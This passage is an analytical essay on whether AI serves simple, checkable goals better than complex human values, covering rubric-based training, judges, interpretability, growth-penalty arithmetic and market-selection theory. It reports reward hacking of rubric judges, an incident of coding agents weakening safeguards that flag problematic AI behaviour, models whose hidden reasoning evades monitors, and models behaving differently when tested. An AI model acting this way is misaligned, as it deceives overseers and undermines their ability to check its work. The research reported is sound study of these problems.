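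The researchers trained a small open model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. Training with a judge that gave a rating from 1 to 10 produced a score of 23.9%. AI-written checklists raised this to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for checklists written by people. When the AI wrote its checklists without reference answers, the score was 32.0%, about the same as for a judge that had a reference answer but no checklist (31.7%). A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than checklists made for each question.

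So AI can do most of the writing, but it benefits from an example of a good answer. Medicine has plenty of those, while the second owner has few because what counts as living well differs from person to person. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the experiment mainly shows that training on checklists helps a model satisfy similar checklists.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tackles a goal with no reference answer, writing good short fiction. It relies on the fact that models can often recognize a good story more easily than they can write one. The paper calls this difference the generation-verification gap, and measures it by having a model choose the best of several of its own stories and comparing that story's quality with that of a single attempt. The chosen stories were better, and the improvement was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for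 one with 4 billion. This is some evidence that the gap between easily specified goals and others will close, since larger models seem to have more unused judgement that training could draw on.

In their training method, a frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 training steps, the method adds a new criterion and gives it half the total weight, splitting the rest equally among the older ones. A model that has begun to exploit one criterion therefore soon has to satisfy a new one. With a fixed rubric, progress stopped after a few hundred steps, but with this method it continued beyond 1,000. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

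This is better evidence than a rubric score because the readers were people. On FictionBench, which uses an AI judge, the method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model, while a fixed rubric won 57.5%. But on another writing benchmark the two were about the same, with the method scoring 80.9, the fixed rubric 80.3 and the original model 77.0. Readers also judged the stories immediately, and many more important goals take years to judge.

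AI critics keep people involved and are meant to improve their judgement. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. They also found that models may detect flaws that they don't describe, which limits what people can learn from a critic. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AIs argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The researchers could calculate these accuracy rates only because the questions had an answer key. Without one, nobody can tell whether a critic has made people more accurate or just more confident.

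### AI that works on alignment

Better methods may also arrive sooner because AI does part of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even with some error in the ratings, the increase is very large for six months.

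In November, OpenAI published success rates for different kinds of task in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems but only 25% of assignments to write code for running and serving models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the increases don't measure ability alone.

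The results on those two tasks don't quite fit the idea that AI helps most where work is easy to check. The agents usually failed at serving code, even though engineers can test whether it runs and how fast it is. They usually succeeded at deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy, which takes some judgement. Difficulty evidently matters too. Monitoring is also useful for safety, since it can catch unwanted behaviour during training.

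Neither Anthropic's 26% nor OpenAI's success rates show how work is split between specification and capability. The nearest figure is OpenAI's tally of staff contributions, in which safety and alignment work rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, transfers from other areas and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the company Hugging Face. But the increase doesn't show what share of all work went to safety. If safety was 10% of the work in January and everything else grew by 50%, its share in September would be about 12%.

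Specification is only part of that share. Containing agents, securing computers and detecting sabotage all count as safety, but they help both owners about equally, so they don't change the gap. Research on how to find out what people would want after reflection would narrow it, but no one has published a separate figure for that research. A reasonable guess is that it receives a small fraction of the effort, because companies can sell more capable models now and customers rarely pay for better answers to questions about the distant future.

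AI-led research could still help if agents become good at deciding what to study. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, is less encouraging. In the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, but this is weak evidence by itself, since a good decision takes far fewer words than a program.

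Researchers also have to trust the assistants. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If people have to check every alignment result because the agent that produced it may have interfered with the test, they lose much of the time the assistants saved.

### Why the gap might stay open

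Suppose AI makes the checkable part of research ten times as fast and the part that needs human judgement one and a half times as fast. A project to make training more efficient might be 90% checkable, which would make it about 6.4 times as fast overall. A project on what people want after reflection might be 30% checkable, which would make it about twice as fast. The project that serves simple goals pulls ahead, so the gap could widen even while alignment researchers make more progress than ever.

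Training may have a similar bias. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared copies of a model trained on mathematics with known answers to copies trained on conversation with a reward model that never saw a correct answer. The two kinds of training led to almost the same score on a standard mathematics test, 79.8 and 79.2, and similar gains in programming. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, corrected for length and formatting, the copy trained on conversation scored 77.0 and the one trained on mathematics scored 62.8.

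The owner of a checkable goal thus gained from either kind of training, while the owner with complex values depended on the developer's choice. Training on conversation barely reduced performance in mathematics, apart from a small loss on the hardest competition problems, so a developer could have served the owner with complex values better without giving up much.

A more serious obstacle is that models learn to exploit their judges' errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias might favour long answers, flattery or answers that assert their own correctness. Suppose quality and bias are independent and normally distributed across a model's possible answers, and bias has half the standard deviation of quality. If we ignore the noise, bias accounts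 on average for a fifth of the amount by which an answer's score exceeds the mean. Training on such scores is still worthwhile, because the other four fifths come from quality. But once the model has made most of the improvements it can, the bias may still have room to grow. If it does, further training raises the score while quality stands still or falls.

Better judges don't fully solve this, because the rubric may leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical training run that used a strong judge. Three leading AI models then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were shown the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't. Training had improved what the rubric listed at the expense of things it didn't, such as precision, relevance and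 brevity. Someone who saw only the rubric scores would have concluded that the AI now served patients better. The judges without the rubric were also AI systems, so their verdict isn't final, but the reversal is too large to dismiss.

Researchers are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. Motwani and colleagues' changing list of criteria has a similar purpose, and the human readers' verdict suggests that it worked for fiction over about a thousand steps. Nobody has shown that any of these remedies would work in a training run a hundred times longer, with a model better at finding flaws. Late versions of o3 increasingly sided with their grader, which is a reason for doubt.

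Better AI also raises new questions. A principle for choosing between two chatbot replies doesn't settle how much an agent may risk on its owner's behalf during a week of unsupervised work. If AI develops a drug that changes what people find satisfying, "live well by their own standards" could refer to their standards before or after they take it. The owner of the fund rarely has this problem, because a balance means much the same whatever technology produced it. More capable models may also be better at working out what people would say about new cases, so the number of unanswered questions need not keep growing, but the old specification doesn't update automatically.

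AI companies do not claim that the gap will close. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capability. The Decoder quotes Anthropic on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and only computing power limits the pace. Anthropic says that whether anyone can solve alignment in that case is "something we are least certain about", and that rare failures might become more frequent and harder to understand.

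### Looking inside the model

If developers could read a model's goals directly, they could check whether it pursued human values or merely understood them. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain the internal workings of neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team had shifted its focus to safety work likely to have an effect within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

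Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a translation method in which one copy of a model turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In one test, an auditor without access to the training data had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, compared with less than 3% with other tools, but still failed most of the time.

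That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed more than five times out of six. The descriptions also sometimes contain false details. Nobody knows what a pattern of activity really means, so the researchers reward reconstruction instead. This is another case of using a measurable goal in place of one that is hard to check. A description could in principle help the second copy while misleading a human reader.

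Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed systems, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They have also become more urgent, because the written reasoning of newer models is becoming a less useful guide to how they solve problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers are getting better at looking inside models, but it isn't clear whether this progress is fast enough to make up for the change. Even if perfect tools showed her what the AI is pursuing, the second owner would still have to work out what she wants it to pursue.

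### Estimating a halving time

A convenient way to express the speed of closure is the *halving time*, the time in which the specification gap falls to half its size. If the gap shrinks by the same proportion every year, from G₀ at the start to G after *t* years, the halving time is

*h* = *t* × ln 2 / ln(G₀ / G).

Suppose AI's percentile rank among tax accountants is 40 points higher than its rank among marriage counsellors, and a year later the difference is 30 points. If the gap keeps shrinking by the same proportion each year, its halving time is ln 2 / ln(40/30), or about 2.4 years. Unequal effort, tests near their ceiling or judging the counselling by a simple check could distort the measurements and therefore this estimate.

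Small measurement errors greatly change the estimated halving time. If each measurement could be off by three points in either direction, the gap might have fallen from 43 to 27 or only from 37 to 33, so the halving time could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6 years. A longer interval between measurements would help, but companies may change their training methods several times during it.

Overrated answers bias the estimate in a consistent direction, and *Rubric Dropout* suggests a way to detect them. Every 20 training steps, it compares the scores that the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family give the same answers. If the training judge were too generous by a constant amount, its scores would be higher, but this wouldn't make them rise while the stronger judge's scores fell. When the scores diverge this way, the model is learning to get higher scores from the training judge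 without giving better answers.

The same comparison could cover successive generations of models. Suppose the training judge overrated the counselling by 2 points in the first year and by 8 in the second. The gap that seemed to fall from 40 to 30 points would really have fallen from 42 to 38, and the halving time would be almost seven years instead of 2.4. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so this correction is likely to be incomplete.

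Part of the gap may never close, and two measurements can't show whether it will. If the gap measures 40, 30 and then 25 points in successive years, the data fit a floor of 20 points, with the part above the floor halving each year. If the gap had no floor and kept shrinking by a quarter each year, the third measurement would be 22.5. The difference of 2.5 points is smaller than the possible error of three, so the third measurement can't reliably distinguish a gap that will settle at 20 points from one that will eventually close.

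Several kinds of evidence would show that an estimate was too optimistic:

- Rubric scores keep rising while judges without the rubric, or the people affected, see no improvement.
- People who followed an AI's advice are no more satisfied a year later than those who followed an older model's advice.
- Owners with complex values review as many of their AI's decisions as before, although they say they would gladly stop if they trusted it.
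- Models behave better in tests than in use. When Anthropic applied its translation tool, it found signs that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

An estimate could also be too pessimistic. Gains on complex goals might survive much longer training, slow checks might agree with quick ones, or instructions written for one generation of models might work for the next without revision. Any of these would be a reason to shorten the estimated halving time. A pause in training would give the slow checks time to finish.

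The existing data don't give a reliable estimate of how fast the gap is closing. Between March and October, the failure rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54%, which corresponds to a halving time of about 14 months. But these are research tasks that staff chose to hand over, and the mix of tasks may have changed. The fall doesn't show whether counselling is catching up with accountancy, and it could even reflect faster progress on simple goals. The experiments with rubrics follow individual models through a single training run, and Anthropic's 26% measures who leads research, not what the research achieves.

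None of these series tracks both a simple goal and a complex one across several generations of models, using judges that training has not influenced. Until one does, the most defensible approach is to try several halving times for the gap, perhaps one, three and ten years, and to include a case in which part of it never closes.

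## Calculating what a growth difference does to resource shares

A specification gap changes people's shares of resources only if it slows someone's growth. AI may be far better at accountancy than at counselling, but if people with complex values still get rich as fast as everyone else, they miss out on good counselling but keep their share of resources. We therefore need to know how the gap leads to a growth penalty before trying out different halving times.

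### From a gap to a growth penalty

The simplest way is later delegation. Suppose money grows by 20% a year under AI management and by 10% under human management, and the owner of the fund hands everything to an AI at once. As in the earlier example, if the owner who wants people to live well hands over half, her fortune at first grows by 15%. If she instead waits two years and then hands over everything, the fund's owner ends up with 1.19 times as much as she has, and the ratio stays at that level.

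However, each new generation of AI may have to earn her trust again. If she is always a year behind, her fortune today is what his was a year ago. At 20% annual growth, he is 1.2 times as rich as she is. Once fortunes double every year, the same delay makes him twice as rich.

She could also delegate as early as he does and pay people to check the AI's work. If supervision uses up a quarter of her returns, her growth penalty is a quarter. The penalty can rise as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes an hour to make a decision and a person takes another hour to check it, so checking halves the number of decisions. If the AI becomes ten times as fast and the person doesn't, each of her decisions takes 66 minutes and each of his takes six. If growth were proportional to the number of decisions, her penalty would rise from 50% to 91% with no change in the specification gap. She would probably start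 checking only a sample, which is cheaper but riskier.

The risk is leakage, in which resources meant for complex values end up serving a proxy. For example, a donor might endow an AI-run foundation to improve people's lives and find that it spends the money raising a satisfaction score. In the comments on the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano worries more about people giving resources to such a system than about people dropping out of the competition. Dropping out leaves a smaller total for the others to share, but a leak also creates or strengthens a rival.

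The growth penalty can be zero even when the gap is wide. Christiano argues that an AI that understood nothing about its user could at least look for a strategy that is useful for many different long-term goals. If so, its owner's wealth grows as fast as anyone's. She could also match the other owner's growth rate by buying shares in his fund, as long as courts enforced her claim. If something else limits both of them, such as a shortage of electricity, a better AI may not help him much.

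An aligned AI does face a penalty if the fastest way to get rich destroys something people will want later. Wei Dai raises this possibility in the same comments: the AI copies its rival in using up resources, and people realize too late that their goals depended on them. He then sets it aside because Christiano's plan is to settle on the right values, perhaps within 1,000 years, before using most of the universe's resources. That timeline is reassuring for distant galaxies, but less so for a forest or a language that could disappear within thirty years.

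### The odds and the share

Let *S* be the resources of simple-goal actors and *C* those of complex-value holders, growing at rates *g*_S and *g*_C. The odds are *O* = *S*/*C*. A growth rate is the rate at which a logarithm changes, and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

ln *O*(*T*) = ln *O*(0) + ∫₀ᵀ (*g*_S − *g*_C) d*t*.

The log of the odds at time *T* is its starting value plus the accumulated difference in growth. A five-percentage-point difference lasting two years has the same effect as a one-point difference lasting ten years, whether either one comes early or late.

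The share of simple-goal actors is *s* = *O*/(1 + *O*), and it changes according to

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)(*g*_S − *g*_C).

The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.09 at a share of 10% and 0.25 at a share of 50%, so the same difference in growth moves the share almost three times as fast at 50% as at 10%. An accelerating rise in share is therefore not enough to show that the lead is increasing the difference in growth.

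Years are an awkward unit for this calculation because AI may speed up both economic growth and research on specification. It is easier to count doublings of the simple-goal actors' resources. If the growth penalty is *f*, then while their resources double *n* times, those of complex-value holders double (1 − *f*)*n* times, and the odds grow by a factor of 2^(*fn*). (The formula uses continuous growth rates, so yearly growth of 15% instead of 20% counts as a penalty of 23%, not 25%.)

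The share of resources that simple-goal actors end up with depends on how many times their resources double while the penalty is still large. Suppose the penalty starts at 25% and halves every three years, and these actors start with 10% of resources. If their resources double every three years, they end up with 12.5%. If their resources double every three months, they end up with 69%, because twelve doublings fit into each halving of the penalty. But if AI also speeds up work on specification twelvefold, the penalty halves every three months too, and the final share is 12.5% again.

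### Penalties that last and penalties that fade

With a constant penalty of 10%, ten doublings multiply the odds by 2^(0.1 × 10), or 2. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, a share of 18%. The share reaches 31% after twenty doublings, 47% after thirty and 64% after forty.

If the penalty halves every *h* doublings, the accumulated difference has a limit. The penalty after *n* doublings is *f* × 2^(−*n*/*h*), and each doubling counts for ln 2 in the logarithm, so the log of the odds rises by

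ln 2 × ∫₀^∞ *f* × 2^(−*n*/*h*) d*n* = *fh*.

The odds therefore never grow by more than a factor of e^(*fh*). With a 10% penalty that halves every ten doublings, *fh* is 1, the factor is about 2.72, and the share rises from 10% over many doublings and levels off at 23%. If the penalty halved every doubling instead, the share would level off at 10.9%.

A penalty can also approach zero so slowly that the shift has no limit. Suppose it is *f*/(1 + *n*/*m*) after *n* doublings, so it falls to half its initial value after *m* doublings, a third after 2*m* and a quarter after 3*m*. This could happen if each improvement in specification were harder than the one before. The odds then grow by a factor of (1 + *n*/*m*)^(*fm* ln 2), which has no upper bound. The table compares the three cases for a starting share of 10%.

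| Growth penalty | Share after 10 doublings | After 40 | After 100 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 18% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| Starts at 10% and halves every 10 doublings | 15% | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| Starts at 10% and falls as 1/(1 + *n*/10) | 15% | 25% | 37% | 100% |

The two fading penalties are almost impossible to tell apart during the first ten doublings, although one leads to a share of 23% and the other to 100%. This difference may matter less than it appears from the last column, because humanity could double its energy use only about 44 times before it needed the Sun's whole output, and after 40 doublings the shares are still only 22% and 25%. A penalty that stops falling before it reaches zero is more worrying. If two percentage points remain permanently, they alone double the odds every fifty doublings.

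Leakage differs from a growth penalty because it moves resources from one side to the other. Suppose both sides grow equally fast, but 5% of complex-value holders' resources leak to simple goals at each doubling. After ten doublings, their share falls from 90% to about 54% (90% × 0.95¹⁰), compared with 82% under a constant 10% growth penalty. A small fraction of the larger side's resources is a large addition to the smaller side's, so the first leak alone raises the simple-goal share from 10% to 14.5%.

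Leakage can begin even when simple-goal actors own nothing, whereas a growth advantage only has an effect if they already own some resources. Leakage can also fade. If it starts at 5% and halves every three doublings, complex-value holders eventually keep about 70%.

### A loss that happens once

Christiano and Dai first drew the distinction between one-time and continuing advantages when they discussed saving. In Christiano's starting point, unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and people hold 99%. If the AI saves everything for the distant future, while people save a tenth and use the rest to live well now, people's savings come to 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI's to 1%. The AI then has about 9% of the resources saved for the long run.

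Christiano expected a loss like this to leave the basic dynamics unchanged. Dai called that too glib and stressed how large the loss could be, because people might wish on reflection that they had cared more about the long term. What they gave up would then be more than a matter of taste. Christiano replied that he does worry about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to damage it. On this point they seem to disagree mostly about emphasis.

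Dai also doubts that the advantage would be one-time if people's values are inconsistent over time, and the arithmetic supports him. The 9% figure assumes that people divide their resources once, saving a tenth and reinvesting everything it earns. If they instead keep all their resources but spend nine tenths of the returns every year, their growth penalty is 90%, and the AI's share rises from 1% to 84% after its resources have doubled ten times. People who always plan to start saving next year would end up with this penalty without choosing it.

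A simple goal doesn't necessarily make someone patient. This quarter's profit is easy to specify, but someone who cares only about this quarter has no reason to save.

### Who survives in a market

Economists have long studied a similar question under the name "market selection". They ask whether traders who predict badly lose money to those who predict well until the good predictors own nearly everything. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that if traders are equally patient and at least some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive, and the others' share of wealth tends to zero. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. In these economies,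 survival depends only on how patient traders are and what they believe.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine patience and accuracy into a single number for each trader, the survival index:

ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*b*).

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. The sum runs over all possible events, where *p* is the true probability of an event and *b* is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. A trader vanishes if another trader has a higher index.

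Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening each day. One trader knows this, and an equally patient rival believes the chance is 80%. The rival's error puts them at a disadvantage of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.028 a day. If each trader always saves the same fraction of their wealth, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the rival's typically doubles about every 25 days. An accurate trader who starts with half the wealth has around 94% of it after 100 days. But if the rival's discount factor is 0.98 and the accurate trader's is 0.95, the rival wins, because their greater patience gives them an advantage of 0.031 a day, which is larger than the disadvantage from their error.

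This index captures the disadvantages of the specification gap fairly well. Money an owner spends on supervision leaves her portfolio just as consumption does, so it has the same effect as impatience. An owner who delegates late may trade on worse predictions until then. If either disadvantage persisted at a constant level, it would lower her index by a constant amount, and her share would tend to zero.

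*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) gives an exact condition for surviving a growth penalty, whether constant or fading. An investor survives if and only if its accumulated shortfall in log growth against every competitor stays below some fixed limit. If the shortfall grows in proportion to time, as with the constant penalty in the table, the investor's relative wealth shrinks exponentially. If it grows like the logarithm of time, as with the slowly fading penalty, relative wealth shrinks as a power of time, which is slower but still approaches zero.

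An investor can therefore eventually learn the true probabilities and still see their share of wealth shrink toward zero. Blume and Easley describe traders who all learn these probabilities, though some have more unknown quantities to estimate. One extra unknown makes a trader's relative wealth fall roughly as one over the square root of time, so it drops by a factor of ten between day 100 and day 10,000. These unknowns concern the market, and an owner who only needs flexible influence has no more to learn about the market than anyone else. The result therefore doesn't imply that such an owner would lose wealth because an AI has more to learn about complex values.

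Easley and colleagues also simulated a bounded, permanent shift. Two traders started with equal wealth and learned by Bayes' rule, one choosing among three possible models of the market and the other among four. Both lists included the correct model, which the traders initially gave weights of one third and one quarter. Both traders survived, but the early difference in learning affected the final division of wealth. A formula in the paper's proofs implies that the division settles at 4 to 3, or 57% to 43%, in favor of the trader with three models. When the traders used a learning method that kept making somewhat random choices, the randomness gradually erased the early difference.

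*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind with AI agents. Three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 received readings of the same fact from sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% or 25% of the time. In each round the agents bet their wealth and the winners split the pool. The perfect sensor provided 0.325 more units of information per round than the next best. If that difference carried over fully into growth, forty rounds would multiply the ratio of the best-informed agent's wealth to the second-best-informed agent's by e^(0.325 × 40), or more than 400,000. In all five runs the best-informed agent ended up with at least 99.9% of the pool.

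In a separate part of the experiment, differences in growth also closely matched differences in information. But the theory predicted that agents with identical information would finish with equal wealth, and they did not. The speed also doesn't carry over to real economies, where few people stake everything they own on one question after another.

### When the market results fail

These results depend on conditions that the AI transition may not meet. One is that the economy doesn't grow too fast. Blume and Easley show that in a rapidly growing economy, a trader's share of resources also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. People who expect to be much richer later and to care little about the extra have little reason to save now, while someone who wants the largest possible fund balance always has a reason to save. Many simple goals have this advantage because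 of their content, so closing the specification gap would not remove it.

Another condition is complete markets. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an asset returns twice its price, but an optimist believes it will return three times its price. The optimist saves more as a result, and the accurate trader can't bet against the mistake. After ten periods, the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth has fallen from 50% to under 2%. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that saving so little can be the best choice by the accurate trader's own standards. The economists Tarek Coury and Emanuela Sciubba show more generally that in incomplete markets, some traders survive even though their beliefs never become correct. So having a better AI doesn't guarantee a larger share of resources than having a worse one.

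Selection can also be very slow. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that if everyone has the same preferences, investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate eventually see their share of wealth shrink to zero, but that with realistic numbers this is "excessively slow". Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor who is badly wrong dominate the market. The share at a particular date is therefore usually more useful for our question than the share in the limit, and the odds formula gives it directly.

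### Weak points in the calculation

The formula is correct arithmetic, but it can mislead when each side is treated as a single block. Suppose half of the complex-value holders' resources have a growth penalty of 20% and the other half have none. The average penalty is still 10%, but ten doublings multiply the odds by only 1.6, not 2, because the unpenalized half soon makes up most of the group. Over time the factor approaches 2 but never exceeds it, so even a permanent penalty produces a bounded shift if enough of the group escapes it. However, the people who escape it may be those whose values were easiest to serve. The group's share would then hold up partly because its most demanding values had nearly disappeared from it.

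The economist Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident traders can keep up their share as a group because a few get very rich, even though most lose. Blume and Easley reply that this argument only works with infinitely many traders, because in any finite group nobody stays lucky forever.

The calculation also assumes that nobody joins, leaves or dies. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), people with accurate beliefs die before they can benefit from them, and the richest people at any moment are those who made bold bets that succeeded. This turnover weakens selection among people, but it may weaken selection between people and AI-run funds less, because a fund can operate indefinitely.

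People can also switch between simple and complex goals. A founder may spend thirty years increasing a company's profits and then give the money to causes that no simple measure captures. If 5% of complex-value resources move to simple goals at each doubling, 2% of simple-goal resources move the other way, and both groups otherwise grow equally fast, the simple-goal share approaches 5/7, or 71%, wherever it started. With equal percentages it approaches 50%. The long-run split then depends on how often people and their heirs change their minds in each direction, not on the initial lead.

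Taxes, theft and war can move resources in either direction even when growth rates are equal. Taxes could undo a one-time advantage if a government were still strong enough to collect them.

Finally, the examples set the growth penalty in advance and tie it to the specification gap. If large fortunes grow faster just because they are large, a difference in growth could remain after the gap closes, and the table's 23% limit would then be too low.

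## Testing whether an early lead grows by itself

Once the specification gap has closed, each side's share of wealth stays the same unless larger fortunes grow faster. If they do, whichever side is ahead keeps extending its lead, even though neither has better AI any more.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson models this kind of lead for countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every thirty years. Davidson argues that AI able to do mental and physical work could change this, because a country could use its output to add more labour, which would produce more output. Growth could become *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed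 up growth significantly.

His equation for a country's output is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 1.1 and 1, and *k* is 1. At *t* = 0.5 the leader produces 1.1/0.45, or 2.44, and the follower produces 2, so the ratio has risen from 1.1 to 1.22. At *t* = 0.9 the leader produces 110 and the follower 10, a ratio of 11. At about *t* = 0.91 the leader's output would become infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe a period that ends when something runs out.

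The follower reaches every level of output exactly 1/11 of a time unit after the leader, so its delay never grows. That delay produces a small gap in output at the start, when output changes slowly, and a large one near the end, when output rises elevenfold in the same interval. If both countries then stopped growing at some technological limit, the follower would reach it 1/11 of a unit later and the lead would be gone. Davidson also expects followers to catch up at that point, unless the leader has already used its lead to take something lasting, such as the resources of space.

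The result depends heavily on how much the growth rate rises with output. In Davidson's equation the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so while the leader's output grows a hundredfold, it goes from 1.1 times its rival's output to 11 times. If the growth rate rose by only 7% with each doubling, the same hundredfold growth would take the leader from 1.1 times its rival's output to about 1.16 times. Growth would still be superexponential in that case, so evidence that growth is speeding up doesn't show that a small lead will become a large one.

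### Four objections

Davidson first considers trade. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the deciding factor is the size of the trading bloc. The US produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that his argument holds only for a country or bloc with more than half of world output.

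He finds it plausible that the US could pass that threshold by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would put the US at about 70%. The comparison only makes sense if the increase applies to odds, because eight times the US share of 25% would be 200%. Odds of 1 to 3 would become 8 to 3, which is a share of 73%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

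Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on specialized suppliers in many other countries. Davidson is not convinced by this objection. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, its output would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get a better deal.

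But his example assumes that everyone loses the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of it and the others lost half of theirs, both sides would end up with the same output. Real losses would probably be unequal. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US.

Davidson gives more weight to diffusion. The leader has to invent new technology, while followers can copy it, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the US for parts of the twentieth century. OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce just by announcing its reasoning model o1 with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Foreign companies can also buy access to an AI and train their own models on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

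To keep its technology from spreading abroad, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Much of the new technology would also be abroad from the start. Workers in Germany might follow instructions from American AI to build robots in local factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. Davidson concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block this spread. He thinks this would most likely happen if the US and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

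The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of output. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form a bloc at all. Davidson finds the objection interesting but thinks it could fail in several ways. For instance, a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a national government can stop part of its own economy from splitting off.

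He considers the argument fairly strong, especially for a bloc, but he is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

### Whether a six-month lead would be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical analogies that one side could gain a decisive lead even if AI progress is fairly gradual. In the comments on Davidson's essay, he argues that diffusion would be too slow to matter because people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If China were progressing at a hundred times the normal rate, American engineers might still need months to understand a new Chinese product, and by then it would be obsolete. He adds that there would be fewer leaks, because once AI systems do the secret work, no human employees would know the secrets.

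Davidson replies that if AI makes inventing a hundred times faster, it should do the same for copying. Kokotajlo is assuming that followers have no comparable AI, while Davidson is assuming that they can buy the leader's AI or have slightly older systems of their own.

If a follower is *L* months behind and output doubles every *D* months, the leader's output is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's. With a six-month lag, that ratio is 1.4 if output doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month. Kokotajlo expects *D* to shrink much faster than *L*, which would make the ratio grow. If Davidson is right that copying speeds up as much as inventing, *L* and *D* shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same.

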